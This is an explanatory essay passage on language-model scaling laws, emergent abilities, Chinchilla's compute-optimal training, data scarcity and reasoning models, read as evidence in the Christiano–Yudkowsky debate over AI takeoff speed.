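OpenAI researchers had measured the curves in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute, provided that a shortage of the other two didn't hold it back. For model size *N*, with *N*₀ a fitted constant, they found

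*L*(*N*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. The network's shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

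This fit Christiano's view, because it suggested that progress came mostly from scale, which companies increase gradually as they spend more. But Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and said this made it hard to know when to trust them. Two of their equations contradicted each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, so at least one had to fail by then. The contradiction depended on how they divided compute between model size and data, which DeepMind's Chinchilla work revised in 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, still treats scaling laws as empirical models that apply only locally, because their slope can differ from one range to another.

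Kaplan and colleagues also warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, where you can't tell from a smooth total which inventions produced it. They thanked both Christiano and Cotra for discussions and comments on drafts, so Christiano's side must have known about the problem.

### GPT-3 and what each side saw in it

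GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Until then, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant training it further on thousands of examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, instead kept the model's parameters fixed, put examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and let the model continue the pattern. For instance, a user could list some English sentences with their French translations, add one more English sentence, and get its translation.

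They trained eight models with nearly the same design as GPT-2, the largest of which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Loss stayed close to the power law for another hundredfold increase in compute. Scores on many tests also rose steadily with size, including TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Arithmetic did not. The second-largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the difference between it and the full GPT-3 was large:

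| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition and subtraction | about half right | 100% and 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 80.2% and 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |

Brown and colleagues checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, and many of the model's mistakes were ones a person might make, such as forgetting to carry a 1. Other abilities, such as reversing the letters of a word, had not appeared in models of any size.

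In September 2021 Yudkowsky called GPT-3's generality "weirdly shallow". He thought it was less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, but better at a wide variety of tasks that can be recast as producing human-like text. He explained this by saying that gradient descent can memorise shallow patterns much faster than evolution can add genes. This gave AI another route to some abilities, but he thought somebody could still discover the deeper kind of generality. He also remarked that many things had seemed to start working at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3. He took GPT-3 as evidence against Hanson, whose picture of AI as many specialised systems had not allowed for it.

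Christiano found GPT-3 less surprising, because OpenAI had spent about a hundred times more on it than on GPT-2 and he thought it was still really dumb. He expected language models to become more useful fairly smoothly with each doubling of scale. He thought that whether the public saw a jump would depend largely on when companies chose to release something. Yudkowsky asked how he would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the qualitative change that many people felt. Christiano wanted to discuss a particular application instead.

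That November, Yudkowsky answered that one can tell almost nothing from a percentage fall in loss about how far GPT-3 was ahead of GPT-2. He preferred to ask how much more data or computing the older method would need to catch up, the test he was applying to EfficientZero. By that standard GPT-3 was barely a jump, because OpenAI had used almost the same method with far more compute, and the loss was about where the earlier curve predicted. Yudkowsky had conceded a little in October, when he posted a graph of record results in AI as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view, but the arithmetic scores were harder to reconcile with that view.

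### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

By 2022 researchers had collected dozens of similar cases. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores for such an ability stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it past some threshold. They concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

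GPT-3 models began to do three-digit arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing at about 10²² operations and much better at 3 to 5 × 10²³. Similarly, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not beat ordinary prompting until about 10²³ operations.

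Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is especially relevant to takeoff. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without any such change. This is evidence against the idea that GPT-style models had reached a limit that only a new design could overcome. It is also evidence that abilities are hard to forecast, since Brown and colleagues had built GPT-3 and examined its failure, yet guessed wrong about the remedy.

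The thresholds depended partly on how models were designed and trained. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could lower them. They also reported that one way of training models to follow instructions made small models worse and helped only at around 10²³ training operations, though other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models with a different design. The graphs also had large gaps. There was no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, and the second-largest PaLM model had used about a tenth as much compute as the largest. A score that rises steeply between two such points might have risen gradually if models of intermediate size had been trained.

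### Marking an answer all or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created most of the jumps by their choice of metric. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a correct answer is *n* tokens long and the model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

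accuracy = *pⁿ*

while the expected number of wrong tokens is only *n*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates four of its five errors, but under strict marking it still fails about two times in three. Between the last two rows, it eliminates less than one more error on average, but its pass rate rises by 55 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

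Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, which looks like a complete lack of ability. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong in the same answers, the jump turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only if the option the model rated most probable was the right one. They also produced apparent emergence in image-processing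 networks, where nobody had reported it, by choosing a strict enough metric.

Their formula is an approximation, since a model's mistakes aren't fully independent. For example, an error in carrying can make the next digit wrong too. But the formula fits the GPT-3 arithmetic results well, and it explains why the ability to do longer sums seemed to appear later.

Schaeffer drew a reassuring conclusion from this, telling Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that bigger models perform better but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. However, the strict mark is often the one that matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong token may not run. If a model becomes able to complete such tasks over a narrow range of scale, its usefulness jumps even though its error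 rate changes only gradually. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about technology and impact.

### Jumps that remain under other metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they called strict marking "at best an incomplete explanation", because sudden rises also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer in which errors can multiply. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is still all or nothing, since the mark flips from 0 to 1 when the right option overtakes the others. That explains a jump on one question, but a test averages hundreds of questions, so its score should rise gradually unless many of them flip at about the same scale.

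*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) uses two continuous measures in place of accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exams in Chinese. One is the probability the model gave to the right option, and the other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. Both still stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that the Brier score removed the jumps in LaMDA's results, so changing the metric removes jumps on some tasks but not others.

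Abilities are easier to forecast if they appear at a particular loss, because developers who know that loss can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute they need to reach it. But nobody knows that loss until a model has reached it, so such estimates help the second laboratory that develops an ability more than the first.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. No change of metric would remove this threshold, and Wei and colleagues had suggested that multi-step reasoning might work in a similar way. But the minimum depends on the difficulty. Adding layers lets a model solve slightly harder versions, so a sharp threshold at each level of difficulty is compatible with gradual progress across all of them.

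Abrupt changes can also happen during the training of a single model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same point in training. The paper interprets this as a sign of real reorganisation inside the model. Small models differ greatly from the systems in the takeoff debate, but the result shows that gradual training can produce sudden changes in behaviour.

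The dispute remains open partly because people mean different things by "emergent." *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but rises smoothly under a finer one. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought Schaeffer's work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

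### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave the smooth view its best result. OpenAI wanted to know how the model would perform before paying for the full run, because it couldn't afford to adjust the settings of such a large model by trial and error. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted this formula to smaller models trained in the same way:

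*L*(*C*) = *aC^b* + *c*

Here *C* is training compute, *b* is negative, and *c* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never completely predictable. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using partial results from the run. It based the forecast on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code with high accuracy.

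The constant *c* also shows why small changes in loss can matter. If *c* is 1.7 and the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.85, the total loss has fallen by only 7.5%, but the model has eliminated half of the error it could eliminate. Kaplan and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the gap between the loss and *c* might be a better guide to ability than the loss itself.

OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The researchers fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% is as large as a rise from 10% to 100%, though it is almost invisible on an ordinary graph. This fits Schaeffer's argument that the right measure can show progress that accuracy misses. But the method covered only problems that every smaller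 model had solved at least once in many attempts, so it gave no forecast for problems that small models never solved, which matter most to someone worried about a new dangerous ability.

Prediction failed on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, when a good bet lost or a bad bet won. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, because the outcome increasingly skewed their answers. GPT-4 did very well, although the trend suggested it would do badly. OpenAI cited this as an example of an ability that was still hard to predict.

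GPT-4 was weaker evidence about the effects of scale than GPT-3 had been. OpenAI did not publish its size, architecture or training compute, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from scaling up the same design. Yudkowsky had said he would learn something from whether GPT-style systems stalled until somebody found a new architecture. GPT-4 showed that they had not stalled, but only OpenAI knew how much the architecture had changed.

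### Forecasting test scores from loss

Later work explains why test scores are harder to forecast than loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces much of the difficulty in multiple-choice tests to the probabilities that models give the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and the most likely wrong option 0.25, while a larger model gives them 0.35 and 0.40. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model did, but it gets the question wrong. To forecast its score, researchers also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change, which they can't get from a scaling law for loss.

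One remedy is to design tests whose scores follow scale more closely. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) examines another, which is to fit scaling laws directly to tests in which the model writes an answer. Neither remedy helps predict performance on tasks that nobody has thought to test, and Yudkowsky expected the system that ends the world to improve fastest on such tasks. Forecasts based on pretraining also became less complete after 2024, as reasoning models began to gain much of their ability from later training.

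### Why both sides could accept the same curves

The evidence from GPT-3 to GPT-4 rules out the simple ideas that GPT-style models would stop acquiring general abilities soon after GPT-3, and that a good forecast of loss would be enough to predict what the next model could do. But neither Christiano's argument nor Yudkowsky's depended on these ideas. The formula for all-or-nothing marking shows how they could agree on every measurement and still disagree about takeoff.

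Suppose a dangerous project needs 1,000 steps in a row to go right, with no chance to correct a mistake. An AI that makes an error in 0.5% of steps would finish it 0.7% of the time. If the error rate then halves three times, the chance of success rises to 8%, then 29%, then 54%. Christiano could point out that the error rate fell steadily throughout, and that anyone measuring it could have seen the danger coming. Long before then, systems that could reliably finish 100-step projects would also have been useful and attracted investment and attention. Yudkowsky could answer that the AI went from almost certain failure to better-than-even odds after three halvings, and that people would react to the success rather than to the error rate.

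Real projects allow some mistakes, so the actual rise would probably be less steep. How long each halving takes is unknown and matters more. OpenAI released GPT-3 and GPT-4 almost three years apart, at a time when people still did nearly all the research, so the curves between them can't show how quickly errors would fall once AI did the research.

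## Chinchilla and what it was taken to show

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers found that AI companies had been making their language models too big. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter the size of its predecessor, Gopher, but performed better with about the same compute because it was trained on more than four times as much text. Yudkowsky and Christiano had argued in 2021 about how much a single invention could improve AI, and Chinchilla was a new case from mainstream research. The finding also raised the possibility that AI developers would soon run out of training text.

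A company with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The split is compute-optimal if it gives the lowest loss for that amount of compute. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, the training compute is roughly

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

For every token it reads, the model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations.

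Kaplan and colleagues advised in 2020 that a company with ten times the compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Companies used their extra compute mostly to make models larger. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By early 2022 the largest model of the same general type, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters but was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

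### Over 400 models and three methods

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They used the results to estimate the best split in three ways. One was to train models of each size for four different lengths of time, then look up which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 amounts of compute. Another was to fix nine compute budgets and try models of different sizes on each. A model that is too small can't represent enough, and one that is too large sees too little text, so the losses for each budget form a valley with the best size at the bottom. They also fitted this formula to the final losses of all the runs:

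*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, like *c* in OpenAI's formula for GPT-4. The middle term is the penalty for the model's limited size, and the last term is the penalty for limited training text. With these constants, doubling the model's size cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the data penalty by 18%. The best model size grows as *C*^(β/(α+β)), which would be *C*^0.5 if α and β were equal.

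The three methods gave similar answers, which were far from the earlier law:

| Method | Best model size grows as | Best amount of text grows as | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each amount of compute | *C*^0.50 | *C*^0.50 | 67 billion |
| Different sizes on a fixed budget | *C*^0.49 | *C*^0.51 | 63 billion |
| Formula fitted to all the losses | *C*^0.46 | *C*^0.54 | 40 billion |
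| Kaplan and colleagues | *C*^0.73 | *C*^0.27 | |

Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a company with ten times the compute should make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times larger. At Gopher's compute budget, the best ratio was about 20 training tokens per parameter.

GPT-3 shows how much difference this makes. Its training compute was about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations

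If *D* = 20*N*, then 6*ND* = 120*N*². Setting this equal to 3.15 × 10²³ gives *N* as about 51 billion. With the same compute, OpenAI could have trained a model less than a third of GPT-3's size on about 1 trillion tokens.

### The test against Gopher

DeepMind tested the rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind described the two models' training compute as equal, although the 6*ND* approximation gives Chinchilla about 17% more.

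Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on the MMLU exams against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. On 62 tasks from BIG-Bench it averaged 65.1% against 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also beat GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing on nearly every test they had in common. Because it was smaller, it also took much less compute to run.

Some of this lead may have had other causes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* warns that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test material. DeepMind had also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and stored some numbers more precisely, and these changes helped smaller models too. A smaller experiment gave a fairer comparison. Using 10²¹ operations for each, the researchers trained a model with 4.7 billion parameters, roughly the best size according to Kaplan's law, and one with 2.8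 billion, the size they recommended themselves. They kept the main training settings the same, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the earlier law was different

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Researchers usually lower it during training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models, so its figures for shorter training came from partway through long runs, before the rate had fallen. This made training on less text look worse than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best split between model size and training text seemed to shift slightly as models grew.

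Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the model's vocabulary. A small model with six layers, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 512 numbers for each token has about 16 million parameters in its embeddings and 19 million elsewhere, so Kaplan's method would leave out nearly half of them. In a model of Chinchilla's size, the embeddings make up less than 1%. As models grow, a count that omits embeddings therefore rises faster than the true size, which exaggerates how quickly the best size increases with compute. When Pearce and Song simulated DeepMind's study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

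*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) also identifies a problem in how the compute used by a model's last layer was counted, along with poorly chosen training settings. Both investigations recovered Chinchilla's exponent without lowering the learning rate during training, so the cause DeepMind proposed was probably not the main one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports DeepMind's practical advice.

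The mistake is relevant to takeoff because Kaplan's power laws had fitted the data over a wide range of scales. A smooth curve can come from models that are all inefficient in the same way. Such a curve predicts fairly well what the current method will achieve, but it can't show how much better another method would be.

### What Epoch found wrong with the constants

Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the fitted formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a graph in the paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They used 240 of these points and got quite different constants:

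*L*(*N*, *D*) = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

DeepMind's formula was inconsistent with its other two methods. The formula implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, but DeepMind used 20. The formula's margins of error were also far too narrow. Justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably did fewer than 500.

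Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it found the best constants, because the researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The corrected formula gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, so correcting the constants did not change the rule for building models.

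The constants matter because other people used them to work out how much AI was losing from a shortage of data. Putting Gopher and Chinchilla into both versions of the formula gives these penalties:

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher, limited size | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Gopher, limited text | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla, limited size | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Chinchilla, limited text | 0.16 | 0.08 |

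Gopher was limited much more by its training data than by its size under both the published and the corrected constants. Chinchilla's data penalty was still twice its size penalty under the published constants, but the two are about equal under the corrected ones. The published constants also imply that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, whereas the corrected constants imply that its loss would be lower.

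### A cheap gain that companies missed

In *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, Nardo (2022) asked whether Chinchilla should make people expect a gradual or sudden takeoff. The essay lists eight implications but doesn't answer that question. It does describe language models as having plenty of room for easy improvement, since companies could make them better immediately without more compute or new inventions.

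This is a difficulty for Christiano's argument that well-funded people make easy improvements as soon as they can. When he and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, Christiano could answer that the area was neglected, but the size of language models was not a neglected subject in 2022. The largest of DeepMind's nine fixed compute budgets was about half a percent of the compute used to train Gopher, so several companies could have run the experiments in 2020. If a gain like this could go unnoticed for two years at the centre of the field, perhaps a larger one could too. This inference from Yudkowsky's general argument is the best case for reading Chinchilla as evidence for his side.

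Nardo also explained why the mistake lasted. Kaplan's law implied that companies should not use much of their compute on extra text, so they didn't run the large experiments that would have proved it wrong. The answer may also have spread slowly after DeepMind found it. Google Brain, an AI team with the same owner as DeepMind, spent about $12 million training PaLM, and Nardo estimated that $9 million of this was wasted because DeepMind hadn't shared its results. That estimate relies on the faulty constants. With the corrected constants and Nardo's other numbers, the estimated waste falls to about half the budget.

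However, companies hadn't followed Kaplan's law strictly. Nardo found that across 45 language models published between 2018 and August 2022, model size roughly tripled each year and the amount of training text grew about 2.3 times. Under Kaplan's law, size would have quadrupled each year and text would have grown only 1.7 times. Companies were already partway towards DeepMind's recommendation, although they may not have known why it was better.

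Christiano could also reply that the language-model field was still small in 2022, and that the larger field he expected to produce transformative AI would presumably have found the mistake sooner because more people would be looking. This is reasonable, but it makes his claim harder to test, because anyone defending it can always say that the field wasn't big enough yet. One of Nardo's readers raised a further difficulty, that discovering a large missed gain is evidence that such gains exist but also leaves one fewer to find.

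### How large the gain was

It matters to Yudkowsky's side whether Chinchilla was a big jump or only a late one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from Kaplan's law to DeepMind's could cut a company's compute by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and 4 for models the size of PaLM. Under the corrected formula, DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

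Christiano had described to Filan a trend in which costs halve every year. At that rate, a twofold gain is one year of ordinary progress and a fourfold gain is two. Christiano had set a fourfold gain as his threshold for surprise, and Chinchilla reached it only at the top of the estimated range. By this measure, Chinchilla looks like one of the many modest improvements that make up a smooth trend, although it arrived later than it should have.

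Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* makes a more general argument for treating such gains as modest. If making AI better requires exponentially more compute, a year of better methods reduces the compute needed by a constant factor of about three, but further improvement still requires exponentially more. On this view, a method like Chinchilla's improves AI somewhat without slowing the growth in compute needed for each further improvement.

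The two laws eventually diverge, though. *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* finds that they behave similarly within a certain range, but that loss keeps falling towards zero under Kaplan's law and levels off at *E* under DeepMind's. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the advantage of switching to DeepMind's law grows with scale, although it stays below tenfold across much of the range that companies use. The advantage would have become large if companies had kept following Kaplan's law for many more years.

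Chinchilla's improvement looked more dramatic in test scores. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by an AI would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, passing the 2023 forecast more than a year early. But Gopher had already passed the 2022 forecast using the old recipe, so the forecasters had underestimated ordinary scaling as well. A small gain in compute can also produce a noticeable gain in test scores, for the same reasons that abilities seemed to emerge suddenly in GPT-3.

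Chinchilla therefore does little to settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. It weakens the claim that a competitive industry takes easy gains immediately, but it is much weaker evidence against Christiano's prediction that such gains will be small enough to keep progress continuous.

### Running out of text

The blogger nostalgebraist drew a different lesson in a widely read July 2022 post, *chinchilla's wild implications*. Nostalgebraist argued that language models were now limited mainly by the amount of text, no longer by their size, and that the supply of text might be running out. The post estimated that about 3.2 trillion tokens of text were publicly available.

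At 20 tokens per parameter, that supply of 3.2 trillion tokens is enough for a model with 160 billion parameters, which would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, only ten times GPT-3's compute. DeepMind projected that a 1-trillion-parameter model would need about 21 trillion tokens and a 10-trillion-parameter model 216 trillion. Nardo calculated that companies following DeepMind's rule would use up the public supply by December 2023, and even on the earlier trend by May 2025. After that they could keep making models larger, but each increase would help less.

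A slowdown would have affected the takeoff dispute in two ways. It would have given the world more time before AI became powerful, but it would also have suggested that language models were a dead end and that further progress had to wait for a new method. One reader of Nardo's essay, jacob_cannell, thought the existing recipe clearly couldn't reach human-level general intelligence, because human brains do better with far less data. Nardo assumed that a person takes in at most 100,000 words a day. At two tokens a word, that is under 4 billion tokens in fifty years, and Chinchilla was trained on nearly 400 times as many.

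Nardo saw this inefficiency as a reason to expect faster progress. Language models had become impressive despite learning very inefficiently, so there was a lot to gain from fixing this. Similarly, if a runner reaches the halfway point of a marathon in a good time and you then learn that her shoelaces were untied, you should expect her to finish sooner than you had thought, because she can tie them. Another reader, Paradiddle, objected that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, but nobody knew how to make AI learn from as little data as people do, and research can stall for a long time without such an idea.

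This exchange overlaps with Byrnes's case for an abrupt jump. If language models stalled for lack of text and someone then discovered a method as efficient as the brain's, AI might improve very suddenly. Yudkowsky had also said that a stall in GPT-style systems would support his view, and a data shortage was one of the most plausible causes of such a stall.

Nardo also thought a shortage would affect capabilities and alignment research differently. Far more has been written about making AI capable than about making it safe, so if AI learns fastest where text is plentiful, it will master capabilities research first. That would weaken Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment early enough to matter, although the argument depends on AI learning these skills mainly by reading about them.

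### What became of the shortage

The shortage didn't stop progress. In 2024 Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times nostalgebraist's estimate of the public supply. Companies found much more usable text, mainly on the web, once they learned to filter it.

Companies also began to train models on much more text than DeepMind recommended. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it leaves out the compute needed to run the finished model. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could match its loss if trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. Training would take about 30% more compute, but each answer would take half as much, which is clearly worthwhile for a company with millions of users. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers now train small models far beyond the ratio for this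 reason. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Companies wouldn't have done that if text had been as scarce as people feared in 2022.

Developers also found ways to make more data. In 2022, a reader called ESRogs responded to Nardo by predicting that developers would get around the limit by having models generate text and checking it before training on it. Patel and Han found that filtering and synthetic text accounted for most of the improvement in data, which suggests that this was a good prediction. Pretraining loss at OpenAI fell faster in 2026 than in the years before.

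Nardo's forecast of who would benefit from a shortage also held up poorly. Nardo expected Facebook, Google and Apple to gain an advantage from their private data, and OpenAI to be among the companies that fell behind. But OpenAI stayed near the front, as did Anthropic, which also lacked decades of users' messages.

Some kinds of data are still scarce. An AI can't learn to manage a long project just by reading more web pages, and developers now spend heavily on building practice tasks for such skills. But the general shortage that people inferred from Chinchilla didn't cause the stall that would have supported Yudkowsky. Developers got past it through many separate improvements in collecting, filtering and generating text, which is closer to how Christiano expects a large field to keep a trend going. Language models still need far more data than people do, so nobody has yet found Byrnes's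 more efficient method, if it exists.

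## Reasoning models and the steeper trend

After 2024, AI companies got much of their progress from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good results and depends more on problems with checkable answers than on new text. Developers used it to make reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Several measures of AI ability started rising faster at about the time these models appeared. Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about jumps, so people now had to decide whether a steeper trend counts as a jump.

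### Learning from checked answers

OpenAI released the first versions of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 but explained little about how it had made them. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own model, DeepSeek-R1, in much more detail in January 2025. In its main experiment, DeepSeek took an ordinary pretrained model and gave it maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

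advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore strengthens abilities that a model already shows some of the time, and developers have to keep supplying problems that it can solve sometimes but not reliably.

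DeepSeek's model learned to write longer working, check its steps and try other approaches, because it got more answers right that way. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

Reasoning models also use more computation on each question. Epoch AI found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens in its extended thinking mode. Users can use still more computation by asking for many answers and taking the most common one. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt each and 83% with the most common of 64 answers. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model from four months earlier, solved 12%.

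### The length of task an AI can complete

A competition score can't rise above 100%, so it is a poor way to follow progress for long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a measure without a ceiling, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. One of the paper's tasks, which took people 56 minutes, is to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it.

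METR, where most of the team worked, pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI several times on every task and fits a curve, which one can write as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, *h* is the time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the AI succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

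A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person. An AI is usually several times faster, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for two hours. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

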